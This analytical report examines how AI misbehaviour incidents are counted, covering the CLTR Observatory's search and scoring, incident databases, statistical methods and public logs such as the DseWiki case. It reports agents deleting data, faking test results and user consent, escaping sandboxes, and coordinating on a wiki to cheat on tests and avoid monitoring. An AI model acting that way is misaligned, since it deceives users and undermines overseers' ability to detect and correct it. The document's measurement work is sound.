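The 175 base terms that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list are all in English. The search probably still caught some posts in other languages, because the reaction terms include emoji and people write names like "ChatGPT" the same way in many languages. For example, a Japanese post with a screenshot, the word "ChatGPT" and a skull emoji would match.

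Other matches would be accidental, because one of the base terms, "con", means "with" in Spanish and Italian. If the search treated it as a separate word, it would collect "ChatGPT me mintió con total confianza" ("ChatGPT lied to me with total confidence") but not the French "ChatGPT m'a menti" ("ChatGPT lied to me"). In Italian, "ai" means "to the", so a search with no language restriction could also collect unrelated Italian posts, such as holiday photos. The researchers may have limited the search to English posts to avoid this, but the study doesn't mention it.

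The consequences are greatest for Chinese models. The list of AI terms includes DeepSeek and Qwen but not Kimi or its developer, Moonshot. The post about the agent that impersonated Claude Opus may have matched only because it also named Claude or used a general term such as "AI". The list of products used to merge duplicates includes Kimi but not Qwen, so two differently worded posts about one Qwen incident are more likely to count twice.

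Adding the missing names would help only a little. The Chinese government blocks X, so most people in mainland China who use these models can't post there without a tool to get around the block. Companies elsewhere can also download some Chinese models and build products on them, and a customer who complains about such a product may not know which model it uses. A low count for Qwen would therefore be very weak evidence of how Qwen behaves.

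Conversation datasets give a rough idea of how much an English-only search could miss. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free website and agreed to share. About 53% of the messages were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian, so an English-only search would have missed nearly half of them. Free access probably attracted people who couldn't easily use ChatGPT otherwise, including in China and Russia, so these aren't the shares for all users.

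Once posts are found, a language model also has to score them correctly. *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on this kind of task by having them sort the same sentences by topic in more than 200 languages and dialects. Accuracy was much lower in languages with little text available for training. Models have improved a lot since then, and Claude Opus 4.6 can probably score a Spanish or Chinese post well, so the search terms are likely to be the bigger obstacle in those languages. Scores for posts in Khmer or Amharic would need checking before being used, and the CLTR study doesn't report the languages of its 52 test posts.

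Rescoring Chinese posts with a second model could help, and Kimi K2.5 is a reasonable candidate. It and Claude Opus 4.6 were the two strongest models in MIT's test on 10 incident reports, though that test didn't compare languages.

### Do the incident databases fill the gaps?

The Observatory's exact totals in August 2026 were 306 incidents for July, 158 for June and 1,664 for the year so far, according to a Chinese technology site, IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The better-known incident databases work very differently:

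| Source | How incidents get in | Recent figure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Language models filter posts on X that have an image or share link | 1,664 in 2026, as announced in August | People who don't post on X, other languages |
| AI Incident Database | Editors work mainly from news reports | 148 new entries from May through July 2026 | Technical failures that the press ignores |
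| OECD monitor | Software groups news articles about the same event | About 18,700 incidents and hazards in total | Events with no news coverage |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database | No incidents of its own | Everything the AI Incident Database misses |

The bottom three are less independent than they look. MIT reclassifies the AI Incident Database's reports, so agreement between their charts isn't independent confirmation. The *2026 World Disasters Report* and Time magazine have both used MIT's results, which a reader who also saw the database's figures could easily mistake for separate evidence. The OECD monitor gathers its own articles through a service called Event Registry, but it still depends on journalists to notice an event.

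Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had captured "only a small fraction" of the incidents they found. This is plausible, since only 11 of the 148 new entries in Atherton's roundup fall under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those are about criminals using AI, for example to build phishing sites. By comparison, the Observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone.

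But the study doesn't report how small the fraction was, or how many of the database's incidents the Observatory missed, though there must be many. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed Incident 1697, about a former police officer in California who reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman and her romantic partners. Nobody was chatting with an AI system, so there was no transcript to post. Many harms of this kind fall outside both the Observatory's definition and its search, and a policymaker who wants to know about AI harms in general would need the database as well as the Observatory.

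Whether incidents in other languages are recorded also depends heavily on someone looking for them. At least 15 of the database's 148 entries are about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there, searched the local coverage more closely and then worked backward through older stories. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. But the Kosovo entries do suggest that many other small countries have similar incidents that no international database has recorded, because nobody has searched for them as closely.

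### What never becomes public?

Some incidents are never posted about on any platform. A bank that deploys an AI agent will usually report a failure to its supplier and its own security team, and its employees may lose their jobs if they publish a screenshot. The few cases that become public often do so through leaks. For example, Incident 1471 in the AI Incident Database concerns an agent inside Meta whose advice in March 2026 allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it.

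The gap is even wider for agents that AI companies use or test internally, because there may be no customer in the conversation. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents in which its agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Parekh cites press reports that this data included 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI said it could not notify the people affected. Those users had no suspicious reply to screenshot, so the Observatory's search could not have found the incident through them.

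OpenAI has published some of these cases. It released one batch in September, covered in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, along with a new framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By then it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

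That is a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining in September. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), the original Axios report, cites unnamed sources who said that the systems had, among other things, escaped from sandboxes (isolated test environments), hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring. Many of the incidents were not yet public.

Comparing the Observatory's 1,664 with tens of thousands doesn't show that the public sees only a few percent of real incidents. The larger figure includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't complete the task without escaping its sandbox, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. A million runs like that would produce 15,000 attempts, none of them in ordinary use. Mills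 also reports that most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

The figure still matters because the companies' own tests involve models the public can't use yet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running partly on an unreleased model. If more capable systems are more likely to cause serious incidents, the first such incidents may well happen where no member of the public could post about them.

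### How to measure a gap

Researchers can measure some of these losses directly. The simplest method is to compare two platforms. For example, they could search X and Reddit for posts from the same week, using the same terms, and have people score a random sample of the results without knowing which site each post came from. The mix of products, occupations and behaviors would be more informative than the totals. If companion chatbots accounted for 2% of incidents on X and 20% on Reddit, a count from X alone would be a poor guide to incidents involving them. Running the search on X with and without the image requirement would show which posts that requirement excludes.

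For other languages, native speakers should write the search terms, because dictionary translations will miss the phrases people use to complain. Chinese programmers have a stock joke about deleting the database and running away, 删库跑路. That phrase doesn't contain 删除, the usual translation of "delete", so a translated search could miss some relevant posts. Bilingual reviewers could then score a sample of posts, and a model could score the same posts in the original and in English translation. A large difference between the model's two scores would show that language affects the scoring as well as the search.

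A third method tries to estimate how many incidents appear on neither list. Capture-recapture comes from counting animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch have marks. With two lists of incidents, the estimate is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of incidents on both. Suppose researchers find 300 incidents on X and 200 on Reddit in the same month, and 20 appear on both. X caught 20 of Reddit's 200 incidents, or 10%. If X also caught 10% of all incidents, the total is

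$$N = \frac{300 \times 200}{20} = 3{,}000$$

The two lists together contain 480 different incidents, so about 2,520 would be missing from both. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 1,800 to 4,000.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. This is false for AI incidents, since a dramatic story is more likely to appear on both. For example, the deletion of Summer Yue's emails and the attack on the matplotlib maintainer were widely discussed, and both incidents are in the CLTR data and the AI Incident Database.

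Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two platforms can give a figure that is far too low. Suppose there are 10,000 incidents, of which 1,000 are obvious and 9,000 are so subtle that nobody reports them. Users report 250 of the obvious ones on X and 200 on Reddit, including 50 that appear on both. The estimate is 250 × 200 / 50 = 1,000, which matches the number of obvious incidents but is only a tenth of the true total.

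Other problems push the estimate in different directions:

- If people copy screenshots from Reddit to X, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low.
- If people use one site instead of the other, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. Lists from X and Weibo might not overlap at all, and then the formula requires dividing by zero.
- If the researchers recognize only 10 of the 20 shared incidents, because the posts describe them differently, the estimate doubles to 6,000.
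- If half of the 300 incidents on X are false positives that match nothing on Reddit, the correct estimate is 1,500, not 3,000.

A third list would let researchers test for some of these links between sources, but it couldn't reveal incidents that have no chance of appearing on any list. The best check for those would start from the companies' records. A developer could randomly select 200 confirmed incidents from customers' sessions and search for public posts about each one. If it found posts about four of them, public posts would cover about 2% of the incidents the company knows about. Breaking that figure down by type of behavior, language and product would show which gaps matter most, although it would still leave out any deception the company had also failed to detect.

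## Do rising counts mean that AI behavior is getting worse?

An incomplete count can still show a trend. If users posted the same small share of incidents every month, a doubling of posts would mean a doubling of incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared two 32-day periods and found 65 incidents between October 12 and November 12, 2025, and 319 between February 9 and March 12, 2026. The average count rose from about 2 incidents a day to about 10.

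People might simply have started complaining about AI more. To check this, the researchers compared the rise with the growth of two much larger groups of posts on X:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

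### What do the comparisons rule out?

If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, the 65 in the first month would have become about 111 in the last. General growth in talk about misbehaving AI therefore explains only a small part of the rise. A constant rate of classifier error doesn't explain it either, because even if all 65 of the first incidents were false positives, the same error rate would have produced only about 111 false positives in the last month.

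The comparisons are much weaker evidence about the people who post the incidents. Fewer than 1 in 200 screened posts scored high enough to count, so the baseline mostly measures irrelevant posts. Suppose developers who use coding agents started posting three times as many of the agents' failures. The 65 incidents would become 195, but the number of screened posts would grow by less than half a percent. Incidents would appear to have tripled against a nearly flat baseline, even though no AI system had changed.

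The researchers also used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every day in one period with every day in the other. Two periods of 32 days give 1,024 pairs, and the later day had more incidents in about 99% of them, counting ties as half ($U = 1{,}017$). If nothing had changed between the periods, a gap this large would occur about five times in a trillion. That calculation treats the days as independent, which isn't quite right because one story can prompt posts for a week, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

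The test therefore shows that the daily count rose and that a few busy days don't account for the rise, but it can't show why the count rose. The result would be the same if AI systems had misbehaved five times as often or if five times as many people had used them.

In a regression over the whole study period, incident counts grew by about 47% a month. When the researchers controlled for the volume of both groups of posts, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, or about 27% a month. Daily counts varied more than the model assumed, and allowing for this raised the p-value for the remaining growth from less than one in a billion to 0.006. That is still fairly good evidence that incidents grew faster than talk about AI.

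### What can raise a count?

The expected number of genuine incidents in a count is a product of five factors:

$$\text{count} = \text{uses} \times \text{incident rate} \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{posted}) \times P(\text{collected})$$

Each probability applies only to incidents that got through the previous step, and "collected" includes scoring high enough to count. Only the incident rate describes how the AI systems behave. In this invented example, use doubles and people become half again as likely to post what they notice:

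| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents, at 1 in 10,000 uses | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Noticed (50%) | 500 | 1,000 |
| Posted (10% before, 15% after) | 50 | 150 |
| Collected and scored (40%) | 20 | 60 |

The count triples while the incident rate stays the same. A count can even rise when behavior is improving. If use had grown tenfold and the three probabilities had stayed fixed, a 4.9-fold rise in the count would mean that the incident rate had roughly halved.

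The incident rate is also an average over very different products. Suppose chatbots cause 1 incident per million uses and agents cause 100. If agents grow from 1% to 5% of all uses, the average rises from about 2 per million to about 6, even though neither chatbots nor agents behave worse. This threefold rise is about as large as the growth that the screened posts don't explain.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several possible causes of the increase and don't claim to know which ones were responsible. Each affects a different part of the formula:

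| Possible cause | What it changes | Would it mean worse behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| More people using agents | Uses, and the mix of products | No, though more people may be harmed |
| People giving agents more work | Uses, and the mix of tasks | No |
| People reporting more of what they see | Chance of being posted | No |
| More capable models | Incident rate, and perhaps the chance of being noticed | Possibly |
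| Models becoming more inclined to misbehave | Incident rate | Yes |

The timing doesn't help separate these causes, because new models arrived while people were also starting to use more agents. The researchers count at least nine releases of agentic models or frameworks between November 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex.

Someone responsible for public safety might reasonably care about the number of incidents, whatever the cause. If use doubles and the rate of incidents per use stays the same, twice as many people lose their files. But a developer that wants to know whether its training is making models less honest needs the rate.

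### Did OpenClaw cause the rise?

The spread of OpenClaw in early 2026 is the strongest alternative to the explanation that models were behaving worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include its release among the developments that coincided with the increase. OpenClaw gave enthusiasts an agent that could act on their email and files, which probably raised the counts in several ways. More people were running agents with broad permissions. The agents' failures were easy to notice, because users could see that their emails were gone. Many of these users also liked to post about their experiments on X.

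Small changes in several factors can change their product a lot. If use and all three probabilities had each risen by half, the count would have grown by a factor of $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$, slightly more than the observed increase, even with no change in the incident rate.

The search may also have found OpenClaw incidents more reliably than incidents involving some older agents. The search terms include several spellings of OpenClaw and its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. They don't include the agent Manus, although the researchers' program for merging duplicates recognizes that name. A post about Manus could still match if it contained a general term such as "AI".

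Publicity probably raised the count too. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer and the deletion of Summer Yue's email both involved OpenClaw, and both became famous during the final month. Merging duplicate reports kept retellings of Yue's story from inflating the total directly. But a famous story can prompt people to check their own agents or post a failure they would otherwise have ignored. Merging can't remove those posts, because they describe separate events.

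OpenClaw can't account for all the incidents, since the study's examples also include OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Code. It would have to be responsible for about 208 of the 319 incidents in the final month, or roughly two thirds, to explain all the growth in incidents beyond the growth in screened posts.

The researchers could check this easily by removing every incident that mentions OpenClaw and recalculating the trend, because their program already looks for product names in each summary. OpenClaw would be the main explanation if the other products' incidents had grown only 1.7-fold, and a minor one if they had grown fourfold. Readers can't do this themselves because the study doesn't give a monthly breakdown by product.

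Based on the published evidence, more use of agents and more attention to their failures could explain the whole rise. A higher incident rate may also have contributed, but the count doesn't show that it did.

### Was July 2026 a record?

On August 28, 2026, CLTR published new figures, including 306 incidents for July. The News International ran the headline *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). The claim of a record looks wrong, because the March paper had already reported 319 incidents in about a month.

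The explanation is that the record belongs to a different period. According to IT之家, the Observatory recorded 338 incidents in the 30 days to August 7, or 11.3 a day, which beat a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. July on its own was no higher than the last month of the study:

| Period | Incidents | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 12 – November 12, 2025 | 65 | 32 | 2.0 |
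| February 9 – March 12, 2026 | 319 | 32 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 30 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 31 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 30 | 11.3 |

The record was also only slightly above the March peak. At the March peak's rate, there would have been about 315 incidents in 30 days, 23 fewer than the new high. Two counts of this size often differ by that much by chance alone.

The rise from June to July is too large to be chance, but it mostly returned the count to its March level after the daily average had fallen by about half. If the counts tracked AI behavior, AI systems would have become twice as well behaved in three months and then lost most of that progress in July, which is hard to believe. Changes in what people were using or posting are a more likely explanation for at least part of the swing.

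A change in the Observatory's methods could also change the count, though neither IT之家 nor The News International reports such a change. If CLTR has replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with a newer scoring model, it would need to rescore the older posts before comparing months, because a one-point shift in scores can greatly change the total.

Other public counts don't help much here, because Atherton totals the AI Incident Database's entries by the date editors added them, not the date the events happened.

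The period covered by the Observatory's total of 1,664 is also slightly unclear. The News International and Eastern Eye both assign the total to 2026. The text of IT之家's article gives only an end date, August 9, and the paper's data go back to October 2025. The News International also reports that monitoring began in November, which is a third possible starting point.

A rough calculation suggests that the total of 1,664 covers 2026 alone. If it went back to October, the Observatory would have found only about five incidents a day from mid-March to the end of May, a sudden halving right after the March peak. If it covers only 2026, the average for those weeks is about seven, which fits a gradual decline toward June. The two readings differ by fewer than 379 incidents, the number the paper found before February 9. A running total can only go up, so it can't show whether the problem is growing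 faster or slower.

### Are the incidents becoming more severe?

According to The News International, the Observatory's researchers also said that a growing proportion of incidents show more severe signs of deception and of conflict with users' intentions. That would matter more than a rise in the total, because wider use of AI would not explain it as easily.

The new examples are worrying. IT之家 describes agents that inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent. One agent imitated its user's writing style in a fake instruction to delete a directory of source code. But the March paper already included similar behavior, such as Claude's "Please deploy" message, and the Observatory's August warning that AI systems "single-mindedly pursue a goal in harmful ways" repeats wording from that paper's abstract. These examples show that the problem persists, but numbers would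 be needed to tell whether it makes up a larger share of incidents.

CLTR may well have those numbers in its harm ratings, which run from no consequences to global catastrophe. The March paper doesn't break these ratings down by month, and neither press report gives severity figures. Publishing the monthly share of incidents at each level would let readers check the claim.

Small numbers would still be a problem. In the paper, only 4.3% of incidents scored 7 or more. At that rate, July would have had about 13 such incidents. A count of 26 would be fairly convincing evidence of a change, but chance could easily explain a count of 20.

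The share of severe incidents can also rise because people stop reporting minor ones. Suppose users report 90 minor incidents and 10 severe ones in the first month. A few months later, they have got used to minor problems such as invented test results, and they report only 45 minor incidents in a month, but still 10 severe ones. The severe share has risen from 10% to 18% without any change in AI behavior.

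Greater access has a similar effect. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that harm depends on what people entrust to an agent as well as how it behaves. If people give agents more important work, the same mistakes will do more damage. A mistaken deletion that would be a nuisance in a hobby project could be dangerous in a hospital's records.

### What does medicine do without a denominator?

CLTR's researchers argued that governments should track AI misbehavior much as they track disease outbreaks, according to Common Dreams. Drug safety monitoring is a closer comparison, because it also relies partly on people choosing to report problems.

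Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme to collect reports of suspected drug side effects in 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The reports don't show how many people took a drug without side effects, and publicity can increase the number of reports. Reports about a new drug sometimes rise for the first couple of years and then fall, even though just as many people are taking it. The Observatory's dip between March and June could have a similar cause.

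Drug safety researchers often get around the missing denominator by comparing the mix of reports. They use a statistic called the reporting odds ratio. Suppose researchers have these reports about two AI products:

| | False claims of finished work | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Product A | $a = 40$ | $b = 60$ |
| Product B | $c = 50$ | $d = 200$ |

Product B has more reports of false claims, but that might only mean that it has more users. The reporting odds ratio is

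$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{40/60}{50/200} \approx 2.7$$

The odds that a report about Product A concerns a false claim, as opposed to something else, are 2.7 times the odds for Product B. A 95% confidence interval comes from

$$\text{ROR} \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d}}$$

which gives about 1.6 to 4.4. Because the whole interval is above 1, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and Product A's false claims deserve a closer look.

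This works because the number of uses cancels out. If twice as many people use Product B, both $c$ and $d$ should double, and their ratio stays the same. General posting habits also cancel out. If Product A's users are twice as likely to post about incidents of any kind, $a$ and $b$ both double.

Posting habits still distort a ratio when they affect one kind of incident more than others. After Yue's story spread, OpenClaw users may have become more likely to post about deleted data. That would raise OpenClaw's ratio for deletions even if OpenClaw deleted no more data than other agents. A ratio would also be misleading if Product A's users were mostly developers, who are more likely to notice false claims.

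A high ratio doesn't mean that a product is more dangerous. If Product A has ten million users and Product B has one million, Product A has 4 reports of false claims per million users and Product B has 50. Product A could be much safer, despite its ratio of 2.7.

A company can make its ratio worse by improving its product. Suppose Product A's developer fixes a fault that deletes files, and the number of other incidents falls from 60 to 20. The ratio for false claims rises from 2.7 to 8, although the number of false claims hasn't changed.

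Researchers who calculate many ratios will also find some that are high only by chance. The CLTR merging program recognizes 20 products and 18 types of action, which makes 360 combinations. If there were no real differences, about nine of them would still have a confidence interval entirely above 1.

The reporting odds ratio could help researchers choose what to investigate in the Observatory's data. For example, a high ratio could be a sign that one company's agents have an unusual problem with faked test results. The ratio can't show whether AI behavior as a whole is getting worse, because it compares products with each other. When a drug produces a signal like this, researchers can use prescription or health records to find out how many people took it, but the equivalent records for AI belong to the companies.

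### Which company data would answer the question?

The most useful denominator would be the number of agent sessions each month, broken down by product, model version and type of task. It should also separate agents that can change files or send messages from those that can only read. Without that breakdown, a shift from chatbots to agents would look like a change in behavior.

No developer appears to have published an incident rate for customers' ordinary sessions in 2025 or 2026. Parekh relayed that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September, but did not give the number of sessions they came from. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5.5's escape attempts has a denominator but comes from a test.

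Some public figures give a partial idea of how much people use agents. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were meant to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. In September, Meta released an agent system, Muse, that quickly gained more than four million users. These figures suggest that the opportunities for incidents were growing rapidly, but they don't measure how much each person uses an agent, which can vary widely.

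Even a company with complete usage figures could produce a misleading trend if it counted only the incidents its monitors flagged, because a better monitor would catch more incidents and make the rate appear to rise. The company could avoid this by having reviewers apply the same criteria to a random sample of sessions each month. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about one incident, far too few to show a trend. A sample of a million would contain about 100, and a rise to 150 the next month would be strong evidence that the true rate had increased.

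## What do public logs reveal that user posts do not?

Users can report only what they notice, but public wikis and many other computer systems record activity whether or not anyone notices it. Their logs can reveal agents that have no customers to report them, including agents that a company is still training or testing. The logs are much less useful for showing who ran an agent or what its instructions were.

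### What does each kind of log show?

| Trace | What is visible | Who can see it | How easily someone could imitate an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki edit history | The text, time and account name of each edit | Anyone | Very easily, with a simple script and an invented name |
| Code commits (saved changes to a project) | The change, with a name and date | Anyone, if the project is public | Very easily |
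| Package uploads | The files, account and upload time | Anyone, until the package is removed | Easily, with a new account |
| Domain and certificate records | A website's name and when someone set it up | Anyone, though some detailed histories cost money | Very easily, since the records look the same whoever creates them |
| Decoy servers | Each visitor's address, commands and timing | Only the operator, unless they publish the results | Less easily, if the decoy tests its visitors |

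Each detail in a log entry is only as reliable as the person or system that supplied it. Wiki editors choose their own names, so anyone can post as "OpenAIResearcher". The wiki's server adds the time, and an editor can't change it. Code commits are less reliable, because the programmer's computer supplies both the name and the date. GitHub separately records when a change reaches the site, as it did for the matplotlib agent, and that time is much harder to fake.

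Package registries, the sites where programmers download ready-made code, record upload times themselves. But they usually remove malicious packages quickly, so an investigator needs to save a copy.

An agent that set up its own website would normally need a domain name and a certificate, a small file that lets browsers connect securely. The organizations that issue certificates enter nearly all of them in public logs, so a new site can become visible within minutes even if nobody links to it. However, ordinary software often requests certificates automatically too, so an entry doesn't show that an AI agent was involved.

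A decoy server, or honeypot, has no real users, so anyone who tries to log in is suspicious. Most visitors are simple attack scripts. To find language models among them, the operator can plant a written instruction, such as a request to spell a word backward. A script will ignore it, a person will need several seconds to read it, and a language model can obey almost immediately. But a decoy can only catch agents that explore or attack unfamiliar servers, so it would miss a coding agent that invents test results for its user.

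### Thousands of messages on an abandoned wiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, is the best example of what public logs can reveal. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on September 4, 2026 (*Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*) that AI agents had turned the wiki into a message board. The agents, which were apparently taking timed tests, shared answers and advice on cheating and avoiding human monitoring.

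After the Hugging Face breach, a group of investigators looked for other agents on the open internet. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to. It suggested early wikis, among others, and the investigators checked each category with a script. This may have worked partly because language models learn from similar text and tend to come up with the same places.

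Willison also summarizes the timeline in the investigators' report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents posted test links on the practice page of another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| June 2 | A moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam |
| June 16 | A surge began, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
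| June 19 | Agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backups with names starting with "ZZZ" |
| June 22 | Activity stopped |
| July 1–2 | Agents made a final burst of edits on a different topic |

Edits to the wiki surged to an average of more than one a minute. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator deleted pages, but investigators could rebuild them from the edit history.

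Even with a complete log, the published totals differ. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) gives 14,666 edits under 3,103 names, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The two outlets may have counted different activity as the agents'.

Neither count of names gives the number of agents, because one agent could use several names or share a name with others. The log contains thousands of names, so the "thousands of agents" in many news reports is an inference.

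### How did the investigators date and attribute the edits?

The dates are the most reliable part of the case because the wiki's server recorded them. They can also be checked against the messages. On June 19, an agent wrote that a deletion sweep appeared to be under way at 14:04 UTC, which anyone with the log can compare with the times of the moderator's deletions. The log also helps to catch mistakes in later accounts. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024, two years too early.

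Attribution took two steps. The investigators had to show that AI agents wrote the messages, and then that the agents were OpenAI's.

The posters' speed was part of the evidence that they were agents, but it is weak evidence on its own, since a spam script can also post every minute. The content of the posts is much more convincing. The posters called themselves and each other agents, and they concentrated on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models. They worked out the order in which a moderator was deleting pages and warned each other about it. An ordinary spam script can't do that, and people are very unlikely to have written thousands of such messages at that pace on a wiki nobody read.

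The evidence for OpenAI varies in strength:

| Evidence | Why it points to OpenAI | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI | An agent may know or guess who is running it | Anyone can choose such a name, and other companies' models sometimes call themselves ChatGPT |
| Most of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud | OpenAI sometimes uses Azure | So do a huge number of other customers |
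| Visitors from OpenAI repeatedly viewed the wiki | Its staff had little other reason to read a dormant German wiki | They might have been investigating someone else's use of OpenAI's name |

ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports an Azure share of 98.5%. Such a high share suggests one organization was responsible for nearly all the activity, but doesn't show which one.

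The visits are stronger evidence because an outsider can't easily make a visit appear to come from OpenAI's network. An edit history records only people who change a page, while a server's access log also records people who just read it. Researchers seldom have access logs because most websites keep them private, but DseWiki's were public.

The investigators also used the visits to infer what OpenAI knew. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI, which the investigators took as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. The timing makes this less certain. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* dates visits from 33 internet addresses attributed to OpenAI to June 26, four days after the main activity had stopped and several days before the final burst.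 Unless there were earlier visits, OpenAI's visits can't explain the stop on June 22, but they do suggest that someone at the company was interested in the wiki by late June.

Together, these clues made OpenAI by far the most likely source. They couldn't show which model the agents were running, what their task was or whether anyone at OpenAI had approved their use of the wiki. Von Arx thought approval was "extremely unlikely", which is reasonable because the agents were discussing how to cheat on their tests.

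### What did OpenAI confirm?

Before the report came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company couldn't respond to findings it hadn't seen. The spokesperson also said the activity in Germany was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach. On September 5, the day after publication, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly.

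That settled the main question of attribution. OpenAI also accepted that what it called the "wiki incident" was a case of misalignment. But Nolan notes that its statement didn't say what the company had known or when it had learned of the activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived, so that report doesn't settle the timing either. (Companies' legal duties to disclose incidents are a separate matter.)

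OpenAI's confirmation helped establish who ran the agents, but outsiders still depend mostly on the wiki's logs and unnamed employees for everything else.

### How long did it go unnoticed?

A person noticed the edits on DseWiki within nine days but treated them as spam. Outsiders did not recognize them as the work of AI agents until late August, about three months after they began. The public learned of them on September 4, 103 days after the first edits on that wiki.

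Anyone could have read the messages during that time, but hardly anyone had a reason to look at an abandoned wiki. A moderator who finds strange lists of links will usually suspect a spammer. People are more likely to notice user posts, because users who complain on X are trying to get attention.

After the investigators published examples, others found more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He was sharing new sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on Discord who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

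These finds are weaker than the original case. Most consist of only a few posts, and many have no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the messages but usually couldn't tell which company was running the agents. When Axios published its article, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

The investigators added 10 more sites to their own report. These may overlap with the volunteers' 14, so the two counts can't simply be added together. Fortune (2026) reported that activity on the newly found sites extended before and after the period in the original report, so the dates from DseWiki don't show when the wider behavior began or ended.

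Searching for known names and phrases works best for finding agents that write like those already discovered, so it could easily miss another company's agents. It also becomes less reliable once the phrases are published, because a prankster can copy them onto any wiki. Messages with server timestamps from before September 4 are much more credible, since few people outside OpenAI knew what to imitate then.

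Some traces are visible only to the people who run a site. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, reported activity by agents that it attributed to OpenAI. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the agents had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent Wikimedia's servers millions of requests. Outsiders could have found the edits, but normally only Wikimedia's staff could see the requests.

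### Which traces do experts consider most useful?

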